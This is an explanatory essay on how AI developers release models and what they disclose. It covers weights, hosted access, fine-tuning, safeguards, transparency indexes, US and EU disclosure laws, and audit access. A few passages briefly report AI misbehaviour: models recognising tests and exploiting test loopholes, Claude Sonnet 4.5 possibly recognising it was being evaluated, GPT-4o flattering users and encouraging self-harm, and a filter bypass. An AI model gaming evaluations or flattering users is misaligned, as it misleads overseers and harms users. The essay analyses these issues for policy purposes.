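# Transparency, proliferation and the staged release of AI models

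## What can be published about an AI model

A developer that has trained a new AI model must decide how much of it to make public. It can keep the model secret, let people use it over the internet, or release the whole model for anyone to copy. The choice affects transparency, which is outsiders' ability to learn and check what the developer has built, what the model can do and how the developer handles its risks. It also affects proliferation, which is growth in the number and kinds of actors able to carry out a given dangerous task with the resources they have. Some developers now use staged release, in which they widen access in steps and gather evidence at each step before taking the next.

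What should be published probably differs from model to model. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), some models could enable acute misuse if anyone can download them, even with safeguards in place, while keeping others closed could hold back open science or concentrate a great deal of power.

### Weights, and where a model runs

A modern AI model is a neural network, a very large web of simple calculating units joined by connections. The strength of each connection is a number. During training, a program feeds the network examples, measures its errors and adjusts the numbers to reduce the errors. The final numbers are the model's weights. Anyone who has them and enough computing power can run the model and alter it, which is why *Beyond the Binary* (2026) places them at the centre of the debate about openness.

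Training a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence by more than 100 experts. Once the model is trained, copying its file costs almost nothing.

Running a large open-weight model requires expensive hardware. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion weights, which fill 405 gigabytes at one byte each. *Beyond Release* (Solaiman, Bommasani and colleagues, 2025) estimated that running it in that form takes at least eight of Nvidia's H100 chips, at about $25,000 each. That comes to $200,000 before servers, electricity and maintenance. At the model's original precision of two bytes per weight, the cost of the chips rises to about $300,000. Newer models can be larger. Mistral's Large 4, released in October 2026, has 1 trillion weights, which would fill about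 a terabyte at one byte each (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model*). But a small version of the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, with 8 billion weights, runs on a personal computer. People who cannot buy the hardware for larger models can rent it from a cloud company.

Whoever runs a downloaded model controls it. Private data stays on the user's machines, the model changes only if the user changes it, and the developer cannot see what the user does with it.

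With hosted access, the weights stay on the provider's servers. Users type into an app, or write a program that sends requests through an application programming interface (API), and the servers return answers. Users need no special hardware. The provider can check who they are, record and limit their requests, and close their accounts.

That control can also work against users. Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had covertly limited the use of its new Claude Fable 5 for AI research and dropped the policy after researchers and developers objected. Users can also lose hosted access entirely. On 12 June 2026 the US government imposed export controls that barred foreign nationals from using Fable 5 and a sister model, Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic (2026) explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* that it suspended both models for everyone because it had no reliable way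 to check nationality in real time. Fable 5 became available again on 1 July. No government order could have had the same effect on weights already stored on thousands of private computers. Download sites such as Hugging Face can remove a model, which stops many casual users, but existing copies remain.

### Fine-tuning and safeguards

Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a smaller set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiological images, or a community might adapt one to a minority language that the developer neglected. Fine-tuning takes far less data and computing power than the first round of training, and some methods reduce these requirements further. Anyone who has the weights can fine-tune the model for any purpose. Some providers also sell fine-tuning as a hosted service, which lets customers adapt the model without receiving the weights.

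Fine-tuning matters here because many safeguards, the measures that limit misuse, are created by training. Safeguards fall into two groups according to where they are located.

Some safeguards are built into the weights. A developer can remove dangerous material from the training data, so that the model never learns it, or train the model to refuse harmful requests. A downloaded copy includes these safeguards, though a user can try to undo them with further training (the section on publishing weights covers how well they last).

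Other safeguards are on the provider's servers and exist only while the provider runs them. They include filters on requests and answers, monitoring for suspicious patterns of use, and account bans. Fable 5 relies heavily on filters that Anthropic calls classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that inspect a conversation as it happens. When a classifier flags a request, an older and weaker model answers instead. At launch this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions on average, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5* (2026), and the company accepted that some of the flagged requests would be harmless. Mythos 5 is the same underlying model with the safeguards lifted in some areas, and at first only a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers could use it.

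A provider can repair or loosen server-side safeguards after release. After Amazon researchers found a way of prompting Fable 5 past its filters, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests. Anthropic started with a very broad filter on biology questions so that it could give people access to Fable 5 while it worked on a more precise filter. The developer of an open-weight model can publish a corrected version but cannot make anyone install it.

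### What a developer can disclose

A developer can disclose at least seven separate things about an AI model, each useful to different people, though openness is often discussed as if it were all or nothing.

- The existence of a model. Governments can use the news to prepare, and rivals can use it to judge what is achievable. Companies do not always share it: as Bengio and colleagues note, outsiders know especially little about systems that companies use only internally.

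- Test results. Customers use them to choose a product, while regulators and researchers use them to judge its risks. Outsiders who want to check the numbers need access to the model, and even that may not be enough. *Claude’s Benchmark Problems* describes the trouble with Fable 5 on a test called Agents' Last Exam. The model passed 22.8% of the tasks it answered itself, but the pass rate was 17.6% on tasks that the safeguards had diverted to the older model. Outside testers were measuring the model and its filters together.

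- Safety procedures, meaning what a developer tests for, what result would make it hold a model back and which safeguards it runs. Twelve companies published or updated documents of this sort in 2025. Regulators and journalists can compare a company's conduct with them, and other developers can borrow from them. Very detailed accounts of a filter might also help somebody who wants to get around it.

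- Training data. Researchers use it to find out where a model's behaviour comes from. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026), published by the Allen Institute for AI, gives the example of a group that searched the training data of the institute's Olmo 3 model and showed that paraphrased copies of test questions can inflate apparent progress. Nobody could have shown that from the model's answers alone. Other developers can also train on published data, as Meta did with parts of a public collection called the Pile. Private or copyrighted material in the data is a reason to hold it back.

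- Methods and code. The code for running a model helps anyone who has the weights. Training code and a description of the method help a different and smaller group, the teams with the skill and computing power to repeat the work or build on it. Code that depends on a company's private software libraries may not run at all elsewhere.

- Weights. Businesses use them to build products and keep their data at home, and researchers use them to examine a model's internal workings. Criminals can use them without anyone watching.

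- Access to a running model. This reaches the most people, since it takes only an account. It lets outsiders test for flaws, as Amazon's researchers did. It also gives competitors something to copy from, through a technique called distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the answers of a stronger one. Bengio and colleagues cite cases in which as few as 1,000 examples from a leading model were enough to fine-tune a highly capable one. So even a closed model leaks some of its capability to others.

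A developer can publish some of these items without the others. One company can publish long safety documents about a model that outsiders can't download, while another can post a model's weights and say little about how it tested them. OECD's *AI openness*, a summary of a primer for policymakers, notes that a developer can also open or restrict a single model's code, documentation, data and weights to different degrees.

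### The range of release

Bengio and colleagues arrange release options on a scale from fully closed to fully open. The table follows their scale but adds a row for restricted access and more recent examples where they exist.

| Form of release | What outsiders can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Internal use only | Nothing | The experimental OpenAI model that solved International Mathematical Olympiad problems at gold-medal level in 2025, unreleased at the time |
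| Hosted access for selected users | Send requests, after the provider has approved them | Claude Mythos 5.1 |
| Hosted access for the public | Send requests through an app or API | Claude Fable 5.1 |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Adapt the model without receiving its weights | GPT-5 |
| Downloadable weights | Run, study and alter the model on their own machines | Kimi K3.1 Pro, Amazon Ergo, Mistral Large 4 |
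| Fully open | All of that, and study or repeat the training | Apertus 1.5, Olmicro |

A developer can release one model under two levels of access at once. According to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1* (2026), Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are the same model with different levels of safeguards, and only members of the company's trusted access programmes can use Mythos 5.1.

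The most capable publicly available models are hosted, but downloadable models follow fairly closely. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, Raschka (2026) measured the lag as the number of days since a publicly available proprietary model first reached the open-weight model's score on a general index of capability. Kimi K3.1 Pro, from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 64 days behind when its weights were released on 4 November 2026. Amazon Ergo, the leading American open-weight model, was 175 days behind on 1 December. Both figures probably understate the lag behind the true frontier, because laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier with models they kept private.

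The fully open examples come from research institutes, and they are mostly much smaller. Swiss universities and a national computing centre built Apertus, which comes in two sizes, with 8 billion and 70 billion weights. The Swiss AI Initiative's *Apertus* site documents its training data, code, weights and methods. Olmicro, which Ai2 released on 30 November 2026, is a set of five models with at most 2.7 billion weights each. It includes checkpoints, copies of the weights saved at intervals during training, so researchers can watch an ability appear and rerun the training from that point with something changed. An institute in Abu Dhabi released six models with training data and code in September, according to Reuters' *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* (2026).

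### Why "open source" is a disputed name

Companies and newspapers often call any downloadable model "open source". The term makes some sense, since anyone can modify such a model, much as programmers modify open-source software.

Critics object that the comparison fails. Programmers write source code, and anyone who has it can read how the program works and rebuild it. Training produces weights, and without the data and the training code, nobody can see what went into the model or rebuild it. The Open Source Initiative, which maintains the standard definition of open source, therefore asks AI developers for information about their data as well. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of the sixteen notable open releases it checked supplied this information.

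The other objection concerns licences, because an open-source licence places very few conditions on users. Both objections apply to Meta's Llama models, which come with restrictive terms and without training code. BLOOM, an older model from the BigScience research collaboration, came with weights, data and code, but its licence restricts what people may do with it.

The argument matters in practice because a law or company policy that favours "open source" AI could cover very different things depending on who reads it. "Open-weight" is the safer term for a model whose weights anyone can download, because it does not imply that the developer has published anything else. However, Mozilla's own publication still has "open source" in its title and uses "open" for downloadable weights throughout.

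### The offence-defence balance

The offence-defence balance is the question of whether wider access to a capability helps attackers or defenders more. It is hard to settle by inspecting a model, because the same skill often serves both. A model that can find a flaw in software can help the software's owner repair it or help an attacker exploit it. *Switzerland’s open AI model could help guard the web* (Ibrahim, 2026) describes this double use in the case of Apertus. Anthropic's filters for Fable 5 treat requests to find vulnerabilities as ambiguous and block them, because attackers and defenders may word them identically. Much then depends on timing and effort, since a defender has to write a repair, test it and get it installed on every affected machine, while an attacker needs only one machine that the repair has not reached.

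## Are transparency and proliferation the same concern?

Transparency and proliferation are separate concerns, but people tend to argue about them together because releasing a model's weights, the most debated kind of publication, can both make the model more transparent and help it spread. The OECD lists independent experts' ability to evaluate a model among the benefits of open weights, and the uncontrolled spread of modified versions among the risks.

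### What each word means

Transparency is a relation between a developer and the people entitled to check it. Anyone making a claim about transparency needs to say who is checking and what they want to know. A regulator may be entitled to read a company's plans for protecting its servers from thieves, while the public may be entitled to know only that such plans exist. Customers, hired auditors and independent researchers have their own rights to information. Disclosure alone also doesn't let people check what they are told. They can check a published test score only by running the test themselves or relying on someone who has.

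Proliferation concerns who can carry out a particular dangerous task. The complaint that a model "spreads dangerous capabilities" is too vague to test unless it specifies the task, the actor and the cost. A testable version would be that a criminal with basic programming skills and $1,000 can now find an unknown flaw in a popular web browser within a week.

Proliferation can be defined exactly by counting the actors who can do a given task. Each actor *i* has resources *b(i)*, which include money, time and skill, and needs at least *c(i)* to do the task by the easiest route open to them. An actor is capable if *c(i)* ≤ *b(i)*. Releasing a model adds to proliferation only if it lowers *c(i)* enough for someone to do the task who could not do it before. A release that makes an easy task slightly easier adds nobody, and the same release might add many actors for one task and none for another.

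Hardware is only one of the barriers to using a model. Solaiman and colleagues point out that an easy interface can let people with little technical skill use a model harmfully, whether or not its weights are public. People used early versions of ChatGPT and Google's Bard, both hosted services, to write malicious code. So a developer can cause proliferation without publishing any weights.

### The argument that they are one concern

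The argument for treating transparency and proliferation as the same concern is that checking a developer's work and copying it both require knowing what the developer did. Each detail that helps a checker may therefore help an imitator, so on this view any increase in transparency also increases proliferation. A developer that withholds information for security reasons also escapes scrutiny, and outsiders can't judge whether those reasons are genuine without the withheld information.

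The claim about information is only partly true. A person with an account on a hosted model can use its skills but may learn almost nothing about how the developer built it. Meanwhile, much of the information checkers want gives nobody a new skill. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored companies on 100 kinds of disclosure about their foundation models, the large general-purpose models on which other products run. These include carbon emissions, the pay of data workers, the largest government contracts and protection for whistleblowers. Perhaps a dozen of the 100 items cover material an imitator could build with, such as weights, training code, training data or the prompts used in tests.

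Some details help both checkers and imitators, and others do not. The philosopher Nick Bostrom (2017), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, described openness as having several dimensions, each a matter of degree, and judged them differently. He was concerned about a race to build superintelligent AI, which involves proliferation in the sense of the spread of the ability to do one particular task. If everyone has the same algorithms, the leading developer has a smaller lead and less freedom to slow down. If making a finished system safe takes six more months, for example, a team that does the work may lose a close race to a team that skips it.

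This worry applies mainly to science and source code. Bostrom expected publishing them to bring economic benefits in the near term and to make the race closer later. He thought early publication might do little harm, since the ideas would have spread anyway by the time the race became dangerous. A developer could then publish openly at first and stop later, but nobody could treat its early openness as a firm promise to share the benefits of AI. He did not assess data separately, but he observed that once algorithms are public, most of the remaining differences between developers come from computing power and data. This suggests that publishing data would narrow the gap further.

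He was much more favourable to other kinds of openness. He thought sharing safety techniques was "unambiguously good", provided it did not reveal too much else. He also welcomed openness about a project's goals, values and governance, because rivals who expect to gain from each other's success have less reason to cut corners. Openness about capabilities had mixed effects, since it helps society prepare but may also speed up the race.

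Two of Bostrom's observations count against treating openness as a single quantity. First, governments and the public can plan for advanced AI if they know what developers' systems can do and what the developers intend, without knowing the technical details. Second, different kinds of openness can have opposite effects on the same outcome. Openness about capabilities lets a government see when and where to nationalise a project, while publishing the code makes nationalisation harder because more groups in more countries can do the work. Bostrom reasoned from models of competition, without data, and called his conclusions tentative, but the case for separating these kinds of openness does not depend on his forecasts about the race. *Clopen AI* (Krakovna, 2016) reported that AI safety researchers disagreed at the time about the right mixture of openness and secrecy, partly because many feared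 concentrating the power to create human-level AI.

The claim about secrecy is the strongest part of the argument. Developers cite security when they decline to disclose information, and outsiders usually have to take their word for it. But some of this secrecy is unnecessary. Sixteen companies had made voluntary commitments to the US government that included protecting their model weights from theft, but by the end of 2024 eleven of them had published nothing about how they did so. When Wan and colleagues made theft prevention one of their 100 items, eight of the 13 companies they scored disclosed enough to earn the point. Two of the eight, Anthropic and Google, had cited security as a reason for not disclosing other items. Wan and colleagues believe that disclosure at this level reduces security little or not at all.

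Companies also have reasons unrelated to dangerous capabilities for withholding information. Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage disclosure about training data, that companies see their computing power as a competitive advantage, and that reports about risks could expose them to legal claims. This kind of secrecy protects the developer but doesn't slow attackers, which is a good reason to ask whom the secrecy hinders for each item withheld.

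### Four combinations

Transparency and proliferation are different concerns. Some developers that publish their weights disclose a lot and others disclose little, and the same is true of developers that keep their weights private. The numbers in the table are scores out of 100 from Wan and colleagues.

| | Anyone can download the weights | The developer keeps the weights |
|---|---|---|
| **The developer discloses a lot** | IBM's Granite 3.3 (95); Ai2's Olmo 3 and the Swiss model Apertus, both released with training data and code (not scored) | Writer's Palmyra X5 (72); Anthropic's Claude 4 (46), with detailed reporting on risks and safeguards |
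| **The developer discloses little** | DeepSeek-R1 (32); Alibaba's Qwen 3 (26) | xAI's Grok 3 and Midjourney V7 (14 each); the unreleased models with which OpenAI and Anthropic found weaknesses in cryptography in 2026 |

A single transparency score can mislead, as the scores for Claude 4 and DeepSeek-R1 show. Anthropic earned 60% of the available points on risks and 80% on safeguards built into the model, while DeepSeek earned 20% on each. DeepSeek scored higher on the basic make-up of the model (75% to Anthropic's 25%) and on computing power (44% to 0%). Anthropic's disclosures would therefore be more useful to a regulator worried about misuse, and DeepSeek's to an engineer who wanted to build a similar model.

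The bottom right cell contains two different situations. Anyone could pay to use Grok 3 and Midjourney V7, but Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* reports that their makers shared no information about training data or risks. Outsiders can neither use an internal model nor get this information about it. The clearest example is a model whose existence the developer has never mentioned, which can't appear in the table.

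Downloadable weights are also only a rough proxy for proliferation. Outsiders can inspect almost everything about the small, fully open Olmicro models, but these models are probably too weak to bring many dangerous tasks within anyone's reach. A strong hosted model with poor safeguards could enable more people to carry out attacks than the Olmicro models do.

### Do open-weight developers disclose more?

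On average they do, but a few companies account for much of the difference. The 2025 edition of the index covers 13 companies and the model each considered its flagship in May 2025, so some practices may have changed since. Of its 100 items, each worth one point, 34 concern what went into the model, such as data, computing power and labour. Another 30 concern the model itself, including its risks and how it was released, and 36 concern what happens after release, such as who uses it and how the company responds to misuse.

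Seven companies filled in a report on their own practices, and the researchers compiled reports for the other six from public documents, with help from an AI agent. Two researchers scored every item independently and agreed 89.4% of the time. The companies could then respond, which raised their scores by almost ten points on average.

The mean score was 41, down from 58 in 2024. The fall partly reflects a different group of companies and a harder test, in which 55 of the 100 items were new and only nine were unchanged. But some companies also became more secretive. AI21 Labs disclosed the computing power and energy behind its model in 2024 but not in 2025, though it still scored among the top three.

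The five companies with open-weight flagships averaged 50 points, and the eight others averaged 35. But the open-weight developers had the lower median, at 32 compared with 37. IBM, with 95 points, and AI21 Labs, with 66, raised the open-weight mean, while DeepSeek, Meta and Alibaba averaged only 30. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, concludes that openness correlates with transparency but doesn't guarantee it.

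Much of the correlation between open weights and transparency may come from who the companies sell to. IBM, AI21 Labs and Writer sell mainly to other companies, which want to know about training data and risks before they build on a model. Writer scored 72 without releasing its weights. Among the nine companies that do not focus on business customers, the three with open weights average 30 and the six without average 28. With so few companies, this two-point gap is weak evidence of any difference.

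The index could be unfair to open-weight developers in two ways. It leaves out non-profit and academic developers, so Ai2 and the Swiss institutions behind Apertus could not raise the open-weight average. It also gives a single point for releasing the weights, the same as for disclosing water use, although people with the weights can test the model for biases and dangerous skills that the developer never reported.

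The weights don't show how the developer behaved, including which tests it ran before release, which warnings it ignored or whether it paid its data workers properly. The three best-known open-weight developers scored poorly on these matters. Alibaba earned no points on risks, and neither Alibaba nor DeepSeek earned any for monitoring after release.

David Gray Widder, Meredith Whittaker and Sarah Myers West took this criticism further in *Why 'open' AI systems are actually closed, and why this matters* (2024). They distinguished three things openness in AI can offer: transparency, the ability to reuse a model and the ability to extend it. Companies call systems "open" even though they offer very different amounts of each. A downloadable model released with no information about its data is easy to reuse but not very transparent, so it can contribute to proliferation while leaving its developer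 largely unchecked.

Widder, Whittaker and West also argued that even the most open systems leave much of the industry out of view and under the control of a few companies. Building a large model takes enormous computing power, a great deal of often poorly paid human labour, and software tools that large companies developed, such as Meta's PyTorch and Google's TensorFlow. Publishing a model changes none of this, and companies can use the language of openness to argue against regulation. They accepted that full openness makes some forms of oversight possible, so their argument is compatible with the case for releases like Olmo 3. It is mainly an objection to treating a download link as proof of accountability. White, Osborne and colleagues (2024) similarly found that many open generative models lacked the components that outsiders need to understand and reproduce them fully.

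### Where the two concerns meet

Sometimes the same information helps both people checking a model and people trying to copy it. A useful test is whether the checkers could still do their job without the part that someone could reproduce.

Announcing a result can show that something is possible. On 5 December 2026, for example, OpenAI and Anthropic announced that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. According to FORSMILE's *今週のAIニュース9選* (2026), a Japanese news digest, the companies said the weaknesses were in the underlying mathematics and had always been there. They did not say which cryptography was affected, or how or when they had found the weaknesses. They had informed the US government and consulted it about what to publish. They also said there was no imminent threat to the public,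 and that the newer "post-quantum" standards, designed to withstand quantum computers, were unaffected.

The announcement works as a warning even without the method. The two companies moved up their own systems' switch to the new standards from several years away to the first half of 2027. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reported that the US National Security Agency urged "immediate" action on upgrades. But as FORSMILE points out, nobody outside the companies can verify the weaknesses or the assurance that they pose no imminent threat. Government experts could do so if the companies gave them the details.

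What remains could also do harm, because codebreakers would learn from it that there are weaknesses to find and that AI can help find them. Editing could not remove that hint, since the existence of the weaknesses is the whole message. The companies could make the hint vaguer by not naming the affected cryptography, but then other organisations would be unsure which of their systems to replace first.

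A report on a model's safeguards may describe a way around them. Anthropic's account of the bypass that Amazon researchers found in Fable 5 is useful even without the prompts, because readers learn that the filters had a flaw and that Anthropic has fixed it. They can't confirm that the fix works as well as Anthropic reports, but an outside tester who received the prompts in confidence could.

The transparency index awards some of its points only if a company publishes the code and prompts of a test, so that anyone can repeat it. Two of the 13 companies did this for tests of capability, only IBM did it for tests of risk, and none did it for tests of safeguards. For most subjects, such a low rate is a failure of transparency, because nobody becomes more dangerous by reading, for example, the prompts in a test for racial bias. But a test of whether a model can help someone make a pathogen may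 need prompts and marking notes that contain the difficult steps. A developer can then publish the purpose of the test, the conditions, the result and the score that would have stopped the release, and give the rest to qualified examiners. The public learns what the company concluded, and the examiners can check whether it is right. This works only if the examiners are independent, which is one reason rules on outside audits matter. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House has given leading developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors.

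If a test's questions and answers are published, anyone can check the marking and repeat the test, but developers can also train on them, deliberately or by accident, which inflates the scores. None of the 13 companies in the index disclosed how much their training data overlapped with the tests they reported. Keeping some questions secret helps outsiders check what a model can do, and for a test of school mathematics this has nothing to do with proliferation.

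The answers to test questions about weapons or hacking may also teach a dangerous skill. An independent body could keep most of the questions secret, publish a few harmless examples and the marking rules, and run the test on each new model itself. Outsiders could then judge whether the test was sensible, but they would have to trust the body's marking.

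## The case for transparency norms

Transparency norms are rules or shared expectations about what a developer should disclose. A developer can usually tell its checkers most of what they need without helping imitators much, so fear of proliferation is not a general reason to reject such norms. The positive case for them has four steps:

1. Developers have reasons to understate the risks of their models.
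2. Outsiders cannot correct them without information that the developers hold.
3. Governments, users and rival developers make better decisions when they get this information earlier and more fully.
4. Developers should therefore disclose by default, and should have to give a reason for keeping something secret.

### Reasons to understate risk

A developer that reports a serious danger may have to delay a product, pay for safeguards or answer to a regulator. In June 2024, current and former OpenAI employees wrote in an open letter, *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, that AI companies have "financial incentives to avoid effective oversight" and only weak obligations to share what they know about risks. A California State Assembly committee quoted the letter in its analysis of a safety bill.

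Companies do not always act on this incentive. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies could not rule out that their new models would help novices develop biological weapons, and added safeguards before release. But when disclosure is voluntary, outsiders learn of such results only if a company shares them, and they cannot tell how many results companies have withheld.

The main objection to mandatory reports is that a developer with a reason to understate risk still has that reason when the law requires a report, so the law may produce documents written for show. Moses (2026), in the forum post *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, asserted with little evidence that companies' risk reports consistently underestimate threats. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, pointed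 out that some developers report test results only with safeguards switched on, which makes a model look less dangerous than it would be if someone bypassed them.

When reports are compulsory, a regulator can punish a developer for a specific false statement. California and New York both prohibit materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and New York can also fine a large developer that breaks the safety framework it published. But a vague report gives a regulator little to punish, so the effect of compulsory reporting depends on how much detail the law requires and how well the reports are checked.

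### What outsiders can find out alone

Anyone with an account can test a hosted model, but this only sometimes makes disclosure unnecessary. After OpenAI updated its GPT-4o model in April 2025, outside evaluators found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. OpenAI then went back to the previous version, according to *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026). The evaluators needed no internal documents, but they found the problem when the public was already using the model. Outsiders also cannot test a model that a company uses only internally.

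Other questions can't be answered by testing. Some developers try to keep a model from learning dangerous biology by filtering its training data. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues describe two studies in which filtering greatly reduced models' knowledge of the subject, and another that found one version of filtering ineffective when applied to gpt-oss, an open-weight model from OpenAI. Researchers struggle to explain the difference because model cards, the documents that developers publish with their models, often omit how much data the developer removed and how much computing power it used for filtering, and the weights of gpt-oss don't reveal these figures. The omissions also make the method harder for rival developers to adopt.

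Outside testers invited in before release also depend on the time and information the company gives them. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5. According to Charnock and colleagues, testers with three weeks or less can usually find only obvious weaknesses, because they have no time to design new tests or repeat failed ones. In another case, OpenAI assured METR, a testing organisation, that its findings did not contradict OpenAI's own. This helped METR interpret its results, but gave it much less information than access to OpenAI's internal results would have.

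### Whether disclosure improves decisions

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi et al., 2026) says governments face an evidence dilemma. If they regulate AI early, they may entrench rules that don't work, and if they wait for proof, they may leave people exposed to serious harm. Disclosure rules let them gather evidence in the meantime. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) similarly calls mandated transparency the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than detailed rules can.

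There is little direct evidence yet that the reports improve policy. California enacted its law only in September 2025, and its first public summary of incidents is not due until 2027. New York and Illinois have passed similar laws, but the idea's popularity with legislators doesn't show that it works.

A more serious difficulty is that published tests can mislead. Bengio and colleagues report that models now distinguish tests from real use, and exploit loopholes in the tests, more often than they used to, so dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. A government that reads a reassuring score may then make a worse decision than one that knows it has no good evidence.

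Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed low rates of deception in tests, but Apollo raised the concern that the model might have recognised that it was being tested. A reader who sees the rate without Apollo's concern will probably trust the model too much. The third step of the argument therefore holds only if developers disclose the conditions of a test along with the score. Those conditions include which safeguards were on, how many times the testers ran each task, how hard they tried to draw out the capability and whether the model showed signs of recognising the test.

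### Why secrecy should need a reason

Trade secrets and the risk of helping attackers are good reasons to withhold particular details, such as exactly how a developer selected its training data or where it set the thresholds of a safety filter. They don't justify hiding the fact that the developer ran a test, and it can still show the sensitive details to auditors in confidence.

Developers should have to justify withholding information because only they know what they are withholding. Otherwise, outsiders would have to argue for the release of documents they might not know exist. But a developer can claim that almost anything is a trade secret, so a rule that allows exceptions needs some way for an official to examine them later.

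### What the laws require

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) and New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act have nearly the same structure. The texts are in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) and the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. New York's governor signed the final amendments on 27 March 2026, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*. The European Union's AI Act covers more models, and a voluntary code of practice gives companies more detail on how to meet the Act's duties.

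| | California's SB 53 | New York's RAISE Act | EU AI Act and code of practice |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Published** | A safety framework; for each new model, basic facts and summaries of risk assessments, their results and the role of outside testers | The same, with the framework "in detail" | A summary of the training content; under the code, summaries of the safety framework and model reports where they are needed to assess or reduce serious risks |
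| **Sent only to an authority** | Summaries of risks from internal use, normally every three months; incident reports within 15 days | The same summaries; incident reports within 72 hours | Technical documentation on request; fuller frameworks and model reports; reports of serious incidents |
| **May be withheld from the public** | Trade secrets and details that would endanger the developer's cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or break another law | The same | Under the code, details that would weaken safeguards, and sensitive commercial information |

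Both state laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. The fullest duties fall on developers with annual revenue above $500 million, including affiliates. A smaller developer has to publish only basic facts about the model, such as its release date, languages, intended uses and restrictions. The laws define "deploy" to include making a model available for copying, so they cover open-weight releases. A smaller company could therefore publish the weights of a very powerful model without publishing any risk assessment.

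Both laws define a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve a model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, carrying out a serious crime or cyberattack without meaningful human supervision, or escaping control. The definition excludes information that people can already get in similar form from a source other than an AI model.

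The rules on redaction come close to the fourth step of the argument. A developer that redacts part of a published document must describe what it removed and why, as far as the reason for secrecy permits, and must keep the full version for five years. Confidential filings go to the Office of Emergency Services in California and to a new office in the Department of Financial Services in New York. The public can't obtain them through freedom-of-information requests, but each office must publish a yearly report with anonymised information about incidents, from 2027 in California and 2028 in New York.

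Neither law covers proliferation thoroughly. Theft of a model's weights counts as a reportable "critical safety incident" only if it results in death or injury. A criminal group could steal a company's best model, and the company would not have to file an incident report with either state until someone was hurt.

New York can fine a large developer up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. Those sums are small compared with the revenue of the largest developers, so the public embarrassment of a violation may matter more to them than the fine.

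The EU rules require developers to disclose more about how they made their models. Every provider of a general-purpose model must publish a summary of the training content, have a copyright policy, and give technical information to companies that build on the model. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test for risks and reduce them. The AI Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training used more than 10²⁵ calculations, a tenth of the American threshold. The Act exempts some open-source developers from the documentation duties if their models fall outside this category. This exemption treats published weights as a partial substitute for documentation, although they often don't serve as one.

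### Who checks the reports

Developers write most of these disclosures about themselves. An early draft of SB 53 would have required yearly outside audits from 2030, according to California State Assembly records. The disclosure rules in the enacted version require a developer only to describe how it uses third parties and report how far they were involved. New York dropped audits and whistleblower protections from its final law, according to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*.

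On 6 July 2026, the governor of Illinois signed a law that goes further, requiring large AI companies to undergo independent audits every year (ABC7 Chicago, *Governor JB Pritzker signs AI bill into law*, 2026). The audits cover safety practices (Edinger, *Illinois’ Landmark AI Law Sets a New Standard for Oversight*, 2026). California has since created a voluntary scheme of state-approved auditors and a register of auditors that starts in 2029. In September its governor also asked state agencies for recommendations on compulsory verification. However, a bipartisan draft bill in Congress would override state AI laws for three years (Roll Call, *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026).

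### What auditors can learn at each level of access

Even a compulsory audit can reveal little if the auditor may only type questions into the model. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024) gave several reasons in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*. A model accepts far more possible inputs than anyone could try, so auditors have to guess which ones matter and may miss a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave. Queries can prove that a fault exists but can't rule one out. An auditor with ordinary access also can't tell whether a refusal came from the model or from a filter in front of it.

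Access to a model's internals allows stronger tests. An auditor can calculate how a small change to the input would affect the output, and use this to search for harmful prompts much more efficiently than by trial and error. Fine-tuning can bring out a dangerous skill that safety training has hidden. The auditor can also examine what the model represents internally, for example to check whether it tells liberals and conservatives what they want to hear. The auditor could find examples of this in sample conversations, but finding none would be weak evidence that the model doesn't do it. It would be stronger evidence if a separate program could not work out the user's politics from the model's internal activity.

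Auditors can do most of this without receiving the weights. With supervised access, the auditor sends instructions to the developer's servers, which run the test on the model and return the results. Casper, Ezell and colleagues also suggest letting auditors build their tests on a mock model before the developer runs them on the real one, or letting auditors work in a secure room at the company. There is some precedent for working on site, since the International Atomic Energy Agency has more than 300 inspectors who visit nuclear sites. The table compares the options, largely following the analysis by Casper, Ezell and colleagues.

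| What the auditor can do | Queries | Supervised access to internals | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Try test questions and hand-written attacks | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Use internal calculations to search for attacks | No | Yes | Yes |
| Study how the model represents information | No | Yes | Yes |
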